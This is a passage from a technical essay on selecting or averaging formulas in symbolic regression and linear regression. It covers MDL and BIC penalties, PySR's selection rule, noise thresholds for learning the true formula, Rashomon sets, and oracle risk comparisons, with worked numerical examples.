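Two formulas are a small sample, and the first matches a test formula used earlier in *A Bayesian machine scientist*. The supplement to the 2023 study adds a third formula that did not come from the prior, with data generated differently.

The simulated noise was also exactly the kind that the program assumes. According to the preprint, other kinds of noise should not change the qualitative behaviour, but the reported simulations don't test this. Outliers could matter in small samples. Suppose one of 25 readings is off by 10σ and the others have ordinary noise. The squared errors around the true formula then add up to about 124σ² instead of 25σ². A formula with an extra bump that passes through the outlier and leaves the other predictions unchanged reduces the fit term by (25/2) · ln(124/24), or about 20 nats. That reduction could outweigh the description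 length added by several extra operations and constants.

BIC is another possible source of error. With 25 points, it adds a penalty of 1.6 nats for every constant, however precisely the data determine it. *A Bayesian machine scientist* acknowledges that the approximation has limits when data are few or noisy. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe a more accurate version that adds a term for the curvature of the likelihood around its peak, so two formulas with the same number of constants can have different penalties. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the approximation by giving the constants and the noise explicit priors and sampling them together with the formula. The errors near σ show that BIC was good enough at low and high noise. At intermediate noise, where a difference of a nat or two can change the selected formula, the approximation may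 have made the predictions better or worse.

The "MDL model" in the experiment is the formula with the shortest description among those the program visited, so some of the excess error may come from an incomplete search. This is unlikely to matter at low noise, where the shortest description found was on average as short as the true formula's. At intermediate noise, prediction errors alone don't show whether the search failed or found a formula that has a shorter description than the true one but predicts badly.

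### The comparison with PySR

PySR also selects one formula but uses a different criterion. It is an open-source program that evolves several populations of formulas, simplifying them and tuning their constants along the way (Cranmer, 2023, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*).

The comparison with the Bayesian machine scientist comes from the test by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo mentioned earlier. The true formula was a line or a constant, and the datasets had 10 to 1,000 points. PySR ran with its default options, using 31 populations of 27 formulas built from the four basic arithmetic operations. The machine scientist ran for 1,000 steps at 20 temperatures.

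PySR lists the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. By default, it drops any formula whose mean squared error is at least 1.5 times that of the most accurate one. From the rest, it selects the formula with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. When the true formula is a line and there is little noise, this works well because the error falls steeply between the constant and the line, and hardly at all after that.

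When the noise is high, no step on the list produces such a fall, so the largest fall may be due to chance. In small samples, PySR may also exclude the true line from selection. For example, it drops the line if a complicated formula fits ten noisy points so closely that its squared error is less than two thirds of the line's. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found that PySR recovered the line at low noise but overfitted badly at high noise, even with many points.

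The rule also explains why PySR never found the constant. The constant is the simplest formula on the list, so there is no simpler formula from which to measure a drop in error, and the rule can't select it however many data points there are.

Under MDL with equal priors, an extra constant is worth adding only if it reduces the logarithm of the squared error by at least (ln N)/N, which is 0.23 for 10 data points and 0.007 for 1,000. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also ask what prior would make selecting by description length equivalent to selecting by squared error alone. To cancel the BIC penalty, the prior p(m) would have to be proportional to N^((k+1)/2), where k is the number of constants. With 1,000 points, each additional constant would make a formula about 32 times as probable before seeing the data. PySR's final selection rule offsets some of this preference for complexity, but not enough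 in these tests.

### Why a formula that is too simple costs little

At high noise, the machine scientist sometimes replaced the line with a simpler formula. If the selected formula leaves out part of the true formula with mean square δ², its error ratio is √(1 + δ²/σ²), ignoring errors in the constants. This is about 1 + δ²/2σ² when δ is small compared with σ, and doubling σ reduces the δ²/2σ² term to a quarter.

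MDL also limits how large the omitted part is likely to be. With equal priors, it selects a constant over a line only if the constant's squared error is less than N^(1/N) times the line's. This factor is 1.26 for 10 points, 1.05 for 100 and 1.007 for 1,000. If the sample is typical, leaving out the slope therefore raises the root-mean-square error by at most about 12%, 2.3% and 0.3%, respectively. In practice the limits are somewhat higher because the line's operations add to its description length and noise can hide a larger slope, and both effects matter most with 10 points.

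As with the thermometer, the line predicts better on average only if δ² is larger than the squared error from estimating the slope, which is about σ²/N. But MDL usually selects the line only when δ² exceeds about ln N times that error, or seven times for 1,000 points. Between these two values, MDL tends to select the constant even though the line would predict better. The loss is small for a single slope, at most about 0.6% of σ² in a typical sample of 1,000 points.

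The error from overfitting, by contrast, doesn't shrink relative to the noise as σ grows. Each unnecessary constant adds about σ²/N to the squared error, and more if the program chose the formula because it happened to fit the noise. Ten unnecessary constants fitted to 100 points add at least about 10% of σ², whether σ is 0.05 or 50. A rule that errs towards simple formulas therefore does well at high noise when error is measured relative to σ.

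The comparison concerns the selection rule more than the search method. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo see no reason why other programs shouldn't select formulas by description length, and a PySR user could already rank the program's list of formulas this way. Weighting each formula in the list by e^(−L), where L is its description length, would also give a rough model average.

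## The noise level at which the true formula is lost

The MDL model predicts worst at intermediate noise, where MDL often selects a wrong formula whose error is still large enough to matter. As the noise rises, a wrong formula becomes more likely to have the shortest description, but the error it causes becomes smaller relative to σ.

### How often the true formula has the shortest description

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues call the true formula learnable from a dataset if their search program finds no formula with a shorter description. Learnability at a given noise level is the fraction of datasets for which this holds. They generated 40 datasets for each noise level, so a learnability near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

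For the first test formula with 100 data points, the true formula had the shortest description in every dataset up to a noise σ of about 0.6. Above that, other formulas had shorter descriptions in some datasets, and above σ = 2 in nearly all of them. With more data, learnability didn't fall until the noise was higher. For both test formulas, the error ratio of the MDL model peaked at about the noise level where learnability fell.

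The complexity of the sampled formulas changed more suddenly. At low noise, most sampled formulas were more complicated than the true one. Below σ = 2, the program almost never visited a trivial model (one with no operations, such as y = constant or y = x₁). Above σ ≈ 3, most of the formulas it visited were trivial or very simple. The researchers compare this shift to a phase transition in physics.

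Nontrivial models displaced the true formula before trivial ones did. Learnability fell from one to almost zero between σ = 0.6 and σ = 2, where trivial models were still rare.

### Deriving the threshold

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues nevertheless estimate where the transition happens by comparing only two formulas, the true one and the constant. Let V be the variance of the true formula's values over the inputs, k its number of parameters, and Δ the number of extra nats needed to name it, which is ln p(constant) − ln p(true). The mean squared residual is about σ² for the true formula and σ² + V for the constant, which leaves all the variation unexplained. With the BIC approximation, the description lengths are

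L(true) = (N/2) · [ln 2πσ² + 1] + (k + 1)/2 · ln N − ln p(true)

L(constant) = (N/2) · [ln 2π(σ² + V) + 1] + ln N − ln p(constant)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

L(constant) − L(true) = (N/2) · ln(1 + V/σ²) − Δ − (k − 1)/2 · ln N

The first term on the right is what the true formula saves in encoding the data. The other two are what it costs to name the formula and state its additional parameters. The saving shrinks as the noise rises, and the learnability threshold is the noise level at which it only just covers the cost:

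σ² = V / (exp[(2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)/N] − 1)

Suppose V = 1, Δ = 10 and k = 3. With 100 points, the exponent is (20 + 2 × 4.61)/100 = 0.292. Since e^0.292 is 1.339, σ² is 1/0.339 = 2.95 and the threshold is σ = 1.72. MDL can therefore often find the true formula from 100 points even when the noise variance is more than twice the signal variance. The same calculation gives thresholds of σ = 0.73 for 25 points and σ = 3.47 for 400.

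For large samples, the threshold formula simplifies to σ² ≈ NV/(2Δ + (k − 1) ln N). The threshold σ then grows almost in proportion to √N, so enough data will make the true formula learnable at any finite noise level. This approximation overestimates the threshold in small samples, in this example by 33% with 25 points, 8% with 100 and 2% with 400.

The derivation also predicts the height of the error peak. The total extra description length of the true formula is C = Δ + (k − 1)/2 · ln N. At the threshold, the error ratio of the constant, √(1 + V/σ²), equals e^(C/N), which is 1.70, 1.16 and 1.04 for the three sample sizes. Because e^(C/N) doesn't depend on the signal variance V, a stronger signal moves the peak to a higher noise level but doesn't reduce its height.

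### Averaging at the threshold

The study has no corresponding figures for averaging. The figures below come from a separate calculation for the worked example and do not account for errors in the parameters.

Suppose the true formula and the constant are equally probable given the data. Selecting one is wrong half the time and then adds V to the expected squared error, so selection adds V/2 on average. Averaging predicts halfway between the two and always adds V/4.

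| Number of points | Threshold σ | Error ratio of the MDL model | Error ratio of averaging at even odds | Error ratio of averaging over all datasets at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.73 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 400 | 3.47 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Averaging halves the excess error when the odds are even, but few datasets have such odds, even at the threshold. The log odds have a standard deviation of about 3.3 nats with 25 points, 4.7 with 100 and 5.4 with 400, so averaging and selection give almost the same predictions in many datasets. If the log odds are treated as normally distributed to account for this spread, as in the last column, averaging reduces the excess error by 21% with 25 points, 16% with 100 and 14% with 400.

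The same spread makes the transition gradual. With 100 points, learnability in this example falls from 90% at σ = 1.36 to 10% at σ = 2.18, a 1.6-fold increase in noise. The MDL model's error ratio peaks within this range, at 1.09 near σ = 2.0. The peak is at a noise level slightly above the threshold because MDL selects the constant more often there.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues divided the noise by the threshold and found that the learnability curves for both formulas and all sample sizes fell on a single curve. The two-formula calculation is consistent with this, since the range from 90% to 10% covers a factor of between 1.6 and 1.7 at all three sample sizes. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also suggest that the change might be a true, discontinuous phase transition if their estimate of the threshold becomes more accurate as N grows. In the two-formula calculation, however, the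 change sharpens very slowly, and the range would still cover a factor of more than 1.4 with a million points.

### Formulas between the true one and the constant

The threshold is only an upper bound on the noise level at which the true formula stops being the MDL model. Above the threshold, the constant has a shorter description than the true formula. But a third formula may have a shorter description than the true one at much lower noise.

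Suppose, in the example with 100 points, a third formula captures 90% of the signal variance, has one parameter fewer than the true formula and takes 4 nats less to name. To compare it with the true formula, we replace V by 0.1, the variance it leaves out, Δ by 4 and k − 1 by 1. The third formula then has the shorter description above σ = 0.86, half the original threshold. The constant has a shorter description than the third formula only above σ = 2.21. The simulation showed the same order, as other formulas began to replace the true one at σ = 0.6 and trivial models appeared only after σ = 2.

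Such a formula makes the true formula harder to find but improves the predictions. At σ = 1.72, the third formula has an error ratio of 1.02, compared with 1.16 for the constant. A search can therefore lose the true formula long before its predictions get noticeably worse.

In the simulations, the MDL model's description length, averaged over the 40 datasets, matches that of the true formula at low noise and that of the constant at high noise. Near the threshold, especially in small samples, it is shorter than both, and Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that many other models matter there.

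They call this collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same crime. The formulas in the set explain the data about equally well but may have quite different structures. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that such sets seem to be "the norm rather than the exception" in real datasets.

Averaging over a Rashomon set helps more when its formulas' predictions are further apart relative to σ. The size of the set alone doesn't determine the benefit. If the formulas are equally probable, one chosen at random has twice the expected excess error of their average, whether there are two formulas or two hundred.

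*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise and argues that they make simple models a safer choice. A set large enough to contain many different functions is likely to include some simple ones, if simple functions can approximate the complicated ones well enough. Restricting the choice to simple models then loses little accuracy. This argument supports selecting a simple formula over a complicated one, but it doesn't compare either with a model average.

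Far below the threshold, the competitors are overly complicated formulas. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested this case with seven known formulas, 100 data points and noise equal to 10% of the signal's standard deviation. They randomly changed each true formula until they had 100 variants that fitted the noisy data better than it did. A constant is not a serious competitor at this noise level, because the true formula encodes the data in about 230 fewer nats.

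They then ranked the candidates by several criteria. MDL and BIC were the most likely to put the true formula first, and MDL's top choices had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new inputs for six of the seven formulas. No criterion was best on every measure. Their MDL score uses the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters and adds the code length needed to state each parameter to a suitable precision, so it is not quite L(m).

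### Whether another method could find the formula

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues write that above the threshold the true model cannot be learned "by any method". *Uncovering the limits of model discovery* says more emphatically that "no machine scientist, ever" will uncover it. The argument is that probabilistic selection is optimal, so if it can't identify the true formula, no other method can. The research article restricts this claim to learning from the data alone, and to someone with no other information about the true model.

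But that optimality holds only on average over formulas drawn from the prior, so a method with a different prior can do much better on a particular formula. In the worked example with 100 points and σ = 2, which is above the threshold, MDL selects the true formula over the constant in about 21% of datasets. A scientist whose theory already suggests that formula might give it the same prior probability as the constant. This removes the 10 nats and raises the threshold from 1.72 to 3.22 and the success rate at σ = 2 to about 94%.

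A search program can't gain the scientist's advantage by removing the penalty from every formula. Ten nats correspond to a prior ratio of about 22,000, so there may be thousands of equally complicated formulas, and a few of them are likely to fit the noise by chance. The scientist succeeds by knowing which formula to favour. Without that knowledge, the true formula is lost above some noise level, which depends on the prior.

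Just above the noise threshold, the true formula is no longer the MDL model, but it may still have a substantial posterior probability and rank near the top of the list. A forecaster who keeps several formulas instead of only the MDL model may therefore keep the true one.

The threshold also depends on whether the noise is treated correctly. In *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression*, Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025) searched for differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes. Experimenters usually measure the quantity itself and have to estimate its rate of change from those measurements, which amplifies the noise. The researchers simulated logistic growth and a predator–prey system, with 40 datasets for each noise level, and compared three ways of scoring an equation by description length.

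When the program estimated rates from the differences between neighbouring measurements, it lost the true equation at low noise. Smoothing the data first helped at higher noise but made the true equation considerably less learnable at lower noise, because smoothed data look more reliable than they are and the program overfitted them. A third version solved each candidate equation numerically and compared the solution with the original measurements, so it didn't need to estimate rates. It kept the true equation learnable up to very high noise. So when MDL loses the true equation, the cause may be a poor model of the errors rather than a fundamental limit.

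In the third version, the error ratio of the MDL model stayed close to 1 at all noise levels, even near the transition. The other two predicted less well, especially there. Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues compared the predictions with the observed values of each series, apparently the same ones used to fit the equations. This is a weaker test than predicting new data, because an overfitted equation can closely match the values it was fitted to.

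The choice of inputs can matter more than the noise. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, studied the Lorenz-84 equations, a simple model of the atmosphere. Changing one number, the forcing, makes the system settle at a fixed point, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically, without changing the form of the equations. They gave data from each case to PySR and to SINDy, a program that selects terms from a fixed list, and scored the recovered equations from 0 to 1 for having the right terms and coefficients.

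With noiseless data from a large cycle or from chaotic motion, both programs scored at least 0.99 once they had about 2,100 points. With data from the fixed point, neither scored above 0.25, even with 10,000 points. Every measurement at the fixed point comes from the same state, so equations that agree in that state are indistinguishable. V is then zero in the threshold formula, which makes the threshold zero.

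Gallo and colleagues extend this idea to any two candidate equations. The evidence for the true equation over a rival grows with the effective number of measurements times the mean squared difference between the two equations in the observed states, divided by the variance of the errors. Halving that squared difference doubles the data needed. A more informative prior can compensate for weak evidence. For a small cycle, SINDy scored 0.64 and PySR 0.89 when the candidate terms included wrong ones, but both scored 1 when given only the right terms.

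They also removed all the right terms from the list. On two of the five small-cycle datasets, SINDy still predicted held-out data almost perfectly, although its equations contained no true terms. Near-optimal prediction is therefore no evidence that a program has found the true formula, even without noise.

*Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues, 2026) bears on what a program can still learn above the threshold. The researchers used the Bayesian machine scientist to find out which variables influence which. They simulated two quantities, x and y, over 2,000 time steps. Each depended on its own previous value, and y also depended on the previous value of x. They scored each possible influence by the fraction of sampled formulas that contained the influencing variable, so the score used the whole posterior and not only the MDL model.

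The scores identified the right influences at all four noise levels, from σ = 0.04 to σ = 10. At σ = 4 and σ = 10, both above the threshold, the program could not recover the exact formulas, but the scores of the true influences stayed close to 1. The one exception was the effect of x on itself at σ = 10, which scored 0.74. Most of the sampled formulas contained the right variables, so they were not trivial. Here too, other formulas must have had shorter descriptions than both the true formula and the constant.

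The program also failed to recover the exact formula for x at the lowest noise level, and recovered it only at σ = 0.4. The noise in this system changes x itself, rather than its measurement, and therefore changes all later values, so more noise makes x vary over a wider range. At σ = 0.04 the range was too narrow to distinguish the true formula from a good approximation.

Guimerà and colleagues describe the threshold as an upper bound that is typically tight, but use it as a diagnostic, not a guarantee. Calculating it requires V and Δ, which depend on the unknown true formula, so anyone working with real data has to estimate both, usually from the same noisy measurements.

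## Linear regression with signals near the noise level

Selection and averaging can be compared exactly in linear regression with nested candidate models, whereas a collection of closed-form formulas is too irregular. With nested models, the prediction error splits into a separate contribution from each term, so we can work out when averaging is worthwhile.

### The best single model and the best average

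Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, consider n outcomes with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and p predictors in a fixed order. Model k uses the first k predictors. They replace each predictor with the part that the earlier predictors don't explain, scaled to a mean square of one. These components are uncorrelated, and using them doesn't change any model's predictions. Component j has true coefficient θⱼ, so it adds θⱼ² to the mean squared signal. The least-squares estimate of each coefficient has variance σ²/n, which Cui and Yang call the noise level.

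Error here means the risk, which is the expected squared difference between the estimated and true mean outcomes, averaged over the inputs in the data. It equals the expected squared error in predicting new outcomes at the same inputs, minus the noise variance.

The comparison is between two oracles that know the true coefficients. One chooses the single model with the lowest risk. The other chooses weights that sum to one and minimize the risk of the weighted average of all the models' predictions. The second oracle can't do worse than the first, because it can put all the weight on one model.

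The oracle's weights minimise risk and are not posterior probabilities. Its single model is not the MDL model, and may not be the true one either, because the oracle leaves out a real component if estimating it would add more error than omitting it. The oracle results therefore show the best that selection and averaging could achieve, and apply to MDL only indirectly.

### The risk of one component

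If a model includes a component, the error in the estimated coefficient adds σ²/n to the risk. If the model omits the component, the missing signal adds θ². The first oracle takes whichever is smaller:

risk under selection = min(θ², σ²/n)

For averaging, let γ be the total weight of the models that include the component. Averaging multiplies the estimated coefficient by γ, so the component's contribution to the risk is

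(1 − γ)²θ² + γ²σ²/n

This is smallest when γ = θ²/(θ² + σ²/n), and substituting that value gives

risk under averaging = θ²σ²/(nθ² + σ²)

The weight γ corresponds to the inclusion probability in the median probability model, but the oracle calculates it from the true coefficient.

In units of σ²/n, the risk is min(t, 1) for selection and t/(1 + t) for averaging, where t = nθ²/σ² is the strength of the component relative to the noise level.

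| Component | t | Risk under selection | Risk under averaging | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 1% |
| Fairly strong | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Fairly weak | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1% |

Both oracles include strong components almost fully and omit weak ones almost entirely, so their risks are nearly equal for these components. When θ² = σ²/n, including the component gives the same expected error as omitting it. Giving it half weight reduces the error from the missing signal and the error from estimation to a quarter each, so the total is half that of either choice.

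Suppose there are four components. Every model includes the first, and the others have strengths of 9, 1 and 1/9. The best values of γ are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the four models have weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The total risk is 3.11 for the best single model and 2.5 for the best average, which is 20% lower.

When the thermometer's true drift is about 0.10 degrees an hour, the slope has a strength of 1, and the constant and the line predict equally well. At that drift, the best average of the two has 25% less risk over hours 1 to 9 than either formula, but this lowers the root-mean-square error for a new reading only from 0.88 to 0.86 degrees.

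### When the advantage lasts in large samples

In *On improvability of model selection by model averaging* (2022), Jingfu Peng and Yuhong Yang compared the two oracles and found that the advantage of averaging depends on how quickly the coefficients shrink along the list. If they shrink slowly, for example as 1/j, averaging keeps a substantial relative advantage at any sample size, because many components remain close to the noise level. If they shrink quickly, for example exponentially, only one or two components are close to the noise level, and the relative advantage tends to zero as the sample grows.

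Their analysis assumed uncorrelated predictors, equal noise variance for every outcome and no zero coefficients. Xu and Zhang (2022), in *From Model Selection to Model Averaging*, removed these restrictions and allowed models to add predictors in groups. They measured a group's importance by how much it reduces the squared bias, divided by how much it increases the variance. How quickly importance falls from one group to the next determines whether averaging is substantially better than selection.

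Real coefficients may not shrink in any regular pattern, so Cui and Yang look for a condition that works for any sequence, at first assuming that the components are listed from strongest to weakest. For a number c above 1, let f be the share of the best single model's risk that comes from components with strengths between 1/c and c. The relative advantage of averaging stays above some positive level in large samples if and only if f also stays above some positive level for some fixed c. The advantage tends to zero if and only if f tends to zero for every fixed c.

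The formulas for one component explain why. Averaging reduces a component's risk by a fraction 1/(1 + t) if t is at least 1, and by t/(1 + t) otherwise. This fraction is between 1/(1 + c) and one half for components inside the band, and below 1/(1 + c) for those outside it. The overall reduction therefore satisfies

f/(1 + c) ≤ reduction ≤ f/2 + (1 − f)/(1 + c)

If f stays positive, so does the lower limit. If f tends to zero for every c, the upper limit tends to 1/(1 + c), which we can make as small as we like by choosing a large enough c.

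In Cui and Yang's examples, strong components have strengths that grow without limit as n increases, moderate ones have a strength of exactly 1, and weak ones have strengths that tend to zero.

| Strong components | Moderate components | Weak components | Average strength of the weak ones | Limiting reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(1/4) | n^(1/2) | n^(3/4) | about n^(−1/2) | 1/2 |
| n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) | n^(3/4) | about n^(−1/2) | 1/4 |
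| n^(1/4) | n^(1/2) | n^(3/4) | n^(−1/4) | 1/4 |
| n^(1/4) | n^(1/2) | n^(3/4) | n^(−1/8) | 0 |
| None | None | All | Tends to zero | 0 |

With 10,000 observations, the first row has 10 strong, 100 moderate and 1,000 weak components. The moderate ones make up 9% of the components but account for about 80% of the best single model's risk. In the fourth row, the weak components are so numerous that their combined risk eventually far exceeds that of the moderate ones.

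These limits can be poor approximations at real sample sizes. With 10,000 observations, the average strength of the weak components in the fourth row is still 0.32, and the formulas give a reduction of 33%, although the limit is zero.

The best average can reduce risk by at most half relative to the best single model. With p components, the exact limit is (p − 1)/(2p), because every model includes the first component and averaging can't reduce the risk from that component.

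Cui and Yang also connect the advantage of averaging to the Rashomon set, here the models whose risk is within a small fraction ε of the lowest. If the best single model has risk sσ²/n, and the largest and smallest models in the set differ by d components, averaging reduces the risk by at least d/(2s) − ε. For example, if s is 40 and models with 15 and 35 components are both within 5% of the best, the reduction is at least 20%. The number of good models matters less than how much they differ in size. In one of their settings with a million observations, eight models tie for the lowest risk, but they differ by at most 28 components out of more than 1,000, and averaging reduces the risk by only 1.5%.

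### The order of the predictors

Nobody knows the true strengths in advance, so a strong component may come after weak ones. Any nested model that includes it must then include the weak ones too. For such lists, Cui and Yang merge neighbouring components into blocks until the average strength falls from each block to the next. The two risk formulas and the condition on f still hold if we replace each component's strength with its block average.

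Averaging can look impressive when the components are badly ordered, even though both methods predict badly. Suppose there are 21 components, the first 20 have zero coefficients, and the last has a strength of 20. The best single model has a risk of 21 units and the best average has a risk of 11, a reduction of 48%. If the component with the nonzero coefficient came first, both would have a risk of 1. Listing the components from strongest to weakest always gives the lowest risk for both methods.

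### Simulations and diamond prices

Cui and Yang calculated the oracles' risks directly from formulas, without random sampling, at 59 sample sizes between 200 and one million, with σ = 1 and about n^(2/3) components. With coefficients of 1/j, averaging reduces the risk by about 26% at n = 200 and 23% at one million. With exponentially shrinking coefficients, the reduction falls only from 15% to 8% over the same range, so an advantage that is negligible in the limit can persist at realistic sample sizes.

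Two further settings contain about √n strong components. If there are also about √n moderate ones, the reduction falls from 28% to 25% over the same range. If there are only about n^(1/4) moderate ones, the reduction falls from 14% to 1.6%, even though their number rises from 3 to 31.

Cui and Yang estimate the advantage of averaging from data using Colin Mallows's criterion. The square of an estimated coefficient exceeds that of the true coefficient by σ²/n on average, and the criterion corrects for this to estimate the risk of any model or weighted average. They compare the lowest estimated risk of a single model with that of an average. In 500 simulated datasets for each setting, the estimates generally became more accurate as n grew. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true advantage at least 95% of the time, but in the setting with a long block of moderate average strength they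 covered almost the whole possible range. A dataset may therefore provide little information about whether averaging would help.

Their real-data example predicts the logarithm of a diamond's price from its weight, dimensions, cut, colour and clarity. After cleaning, the dataset has 53,576 diamonds, and the largest model has 24 columns including the intercept. They used 15% of the diamonds to order the columns by correlation with price, and 20% for testing. They trained on samples of 500 to 25,000 diamonds, repeating each size 500 times. Mallows averaging had a lower mean test error than selecting a single model by the same criterion at every size, but the difference became negligible in the larger samples.

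The gain from averaging had to be small, because the formulas limit it to half of σ²/n for each of the 23 optional columns. For the oracles, the total is at most 2.3% of the noise variance with 500 diamonds and 0.05% with 25,000.

### Selection and averaging without an oracle

A real forecaster has to judge the strength of each component from the data. Suppose n = 100, σ is known, and the forecaster is deciding whether to add one component, with equal prior probabilities for the two models. If t̂ is the strength calculated from the estimated coefficient, BIC gives the larger model a posterior probability of

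1/(1 + √n · e^(−t̂/2))

MDL includes the component if the posterior probability exceeds one half, which requires t̂ to be above ln 100, or about 4.6. Averaging multiplies the estimated coefficient by this probability. Integrating the squared error over the noise gives the risks of both methods, again in units of σ²/n.

| True t | How often MDL includes the component | Risk of MDL | Risk of averaging |
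|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 13% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 44% | 2.73 | 1.95 |
| 16 | 97% | 1.35 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging improves on MDL the most at t = 4, where MDL is about equally likely to include or exclude the component. At t = 16, MDL predicts better because it usually includes the component in full, while averaging still shrinks the coefficient when the estimate is low. At t = 4, both methods do much worse than the oracles, whose risks are 1 and 0.8. For a component of this strength, the size of the BIC penalty matters more than the choice between selection and averaging.

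Some of this gap is unavoidable. *Risk and resampling under model uncertainty* (2008) cites Yang's theorem that no selection or averaging method can both settle on a true candidate model in large samples, as BIC does, and reduce worst-case risk at the fastest possible rate.

Earlier simulations showed a similar dependence on noise. *Regression with Multiple Candidate Models* (Yang, 2003) compared selection by AIC and BIC with adaptive regression by mixing, which splits the sample to assess the candidate models and set their weights. Selection could have lower risk when the noise was weak relative to the signal, but mixing did better at higher noise, sometimes by a large margin. Mixing also did better than Bayesian averaging with BIC weights.

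In *Combining linear regression models*, Yuan and Yang (2003) looked for a way to tell from the data when averaging is worthwhile. Their measure, perturbation instability in estimation, is based on how much the estimates change when the sample is slightly perturbed. It is large when a small perturbation leads to a different model and very different estimates. In their simulations and real datasets, combining models gave better estimates when this instability was high, and they propose a rule of thumb that uses the measure to choose between selecting and combining. In the table above, a component with t = 4 is the most unstable, because a slight change in the data often changes MDL's decision.

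BIC-weighted averaging can also help outside linear regression. *Model Selection versus Model Averaging in Dose Finding Studies* (2015) compares selection with averaging for curves that relate a drug's dose to its effect. In one scenario with a sample size of 250, a measure of mean squared error was 14% lower for BIC-weighted averaging (1.48) than for BIC selection (1.73). Averaging also performed better on average across the scenarios.

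### One large model instead of several

Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, argue for a third option, using the largest model with a carefully chosen prior. They first fitted a constant and a line to 100 outcomes with σ = 1, varying the true slope from 0.01 to 1. The line was always the true formula. They scored predictions by their log probability, summed over as many new outcomes as in the training data, and treated differences of up to 4 as practically indistinguishable.

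For very small slopes, the constant predicted better than the line. Above a slope of about 0.3, the line's total log score was better by more than 4. This agrees with the risk formulas, which give an expected difference of roughly (t − 1)/2, where t is the signal strength. With 100 outcomes, a slope of 0.3 gives t = 9 and therefore an expected difference of about 4.

Riha and colleagues then tried four ways of choosing between the two models or combining them. The first chose the line only if the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, exceeded 6. The second chose the model that scored better in leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each outcome from all the others. The third was Bayesian model averaging, and the fourth was stacking, which uses cross-validated predictions to choose the models' weights.

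| True slope | Constant and line | The four strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | The constant is slightly better | They predict better than the line |
| Small, where the two models are about equal | Neither has a clear advantage | Bayesian averaging can slightly beat both models |
| Somewhat larger | The constant falls behind | All four do worse than the line, and the Bayes factor rule is prone to the largest losses |
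| Large | The line is clearly better | They approach the line |

Most of the differences from the better model were below 4, with both 20 and 100 outcomes. Always using the line had the best expected performance over the whole range of slopes. The Bayes factor rule did badly at intermediate slopes because a threshold of 6 amounts to a prior probability of about 86% that the slope is exactly zero.

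The calculation for one component gives a similar result. Always including the component has a risk of 1 whatever its strength, while at t = 4 the risk is 1.95 for averaging and 2.73 for MDL. If the component is useless, however, always including it still has a risk of 1, compared with 0.16 or 0.20 for the other two methods. This difference is small for one component but adds up in a large model.

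The prior can prevent this by shrinking the coefficients. If the prior for a coefficient is normal with mean zero and variance τ², its posterior mean is the least-squares estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). This is the averaging oracle's weight, with τ² in place of θ². A large model with a suitable prior can therefore have much the same effect as an average over smaller models.

It is hard to choose a prior that still makes sense when the model has many terms. Suppose each coefficient has a standard normal prior, the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 1. With 30 predictors, the expected variance of the signal is 30, so the forecaster assumes in advance that the predictors explain about 97% of the variation. Riha and colleagues call a prior predictively consistent if the variance of the signal settles at a finite value as the model grows.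 One such prior, R2D2, puts a distribution on the share of variation that all the predictors explain together, then divides that share among them.

Riha and colleagues tested both priors on 100 outcomes with 30 correlated predictors that jointly explained half the variation. With independent normal priors, predictions got worse as the model grew towards its full size. The R2D2 prior prevented this, so the full model could be used safely. In another test, only 15 of 50 predictors mattered, and predictors were added one at a time according to their cross-validated score. The R2D2 prior again allowed all 50 to be included without making predictions worse. With the normal priors, the large models predicted clearly worse, so stopping at a smaller model sometimes helped. Riha and colleagues conclude that when selection improves predictions, the cause may be a poor prior on the larger model.

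A predictively consistent prior can still be bad for a particular purpose. In a simulated medical trial with 150 patients and 100 other predictors, Riha and colleagues applied a single R2D2 prior to all the coefficients, including the treatment effect. When the signal was weak and the treatment accounted for a fifth of it, the 90% intervals contained the true effect only 12% of the time, because the prior shrank the estimate too strongly. Giving the treatment effect its own prior raised coverage to 90% and reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.61 to 0.27.

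The evidence for using one large model is stronger when the alternative is selection than when it is averaging, because Riha and colleagues included averaging only when they compared the constant and the line. All their tests had at least as many observations as predictors. A search over closed-form formulas has no largest formula that contains all the others as special cases, so a forecaster still has to select one formula or average several.

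## Noisy labels and sets of models that omit the truth

In classification, the outcome is a label, 0 or 1, and noise flips some of the labels instead of adding a random amount to a number. The usual measure of a classifier is its error rate, the fraction of new examples it gets wrong.

### Learning intervals from flipped labels

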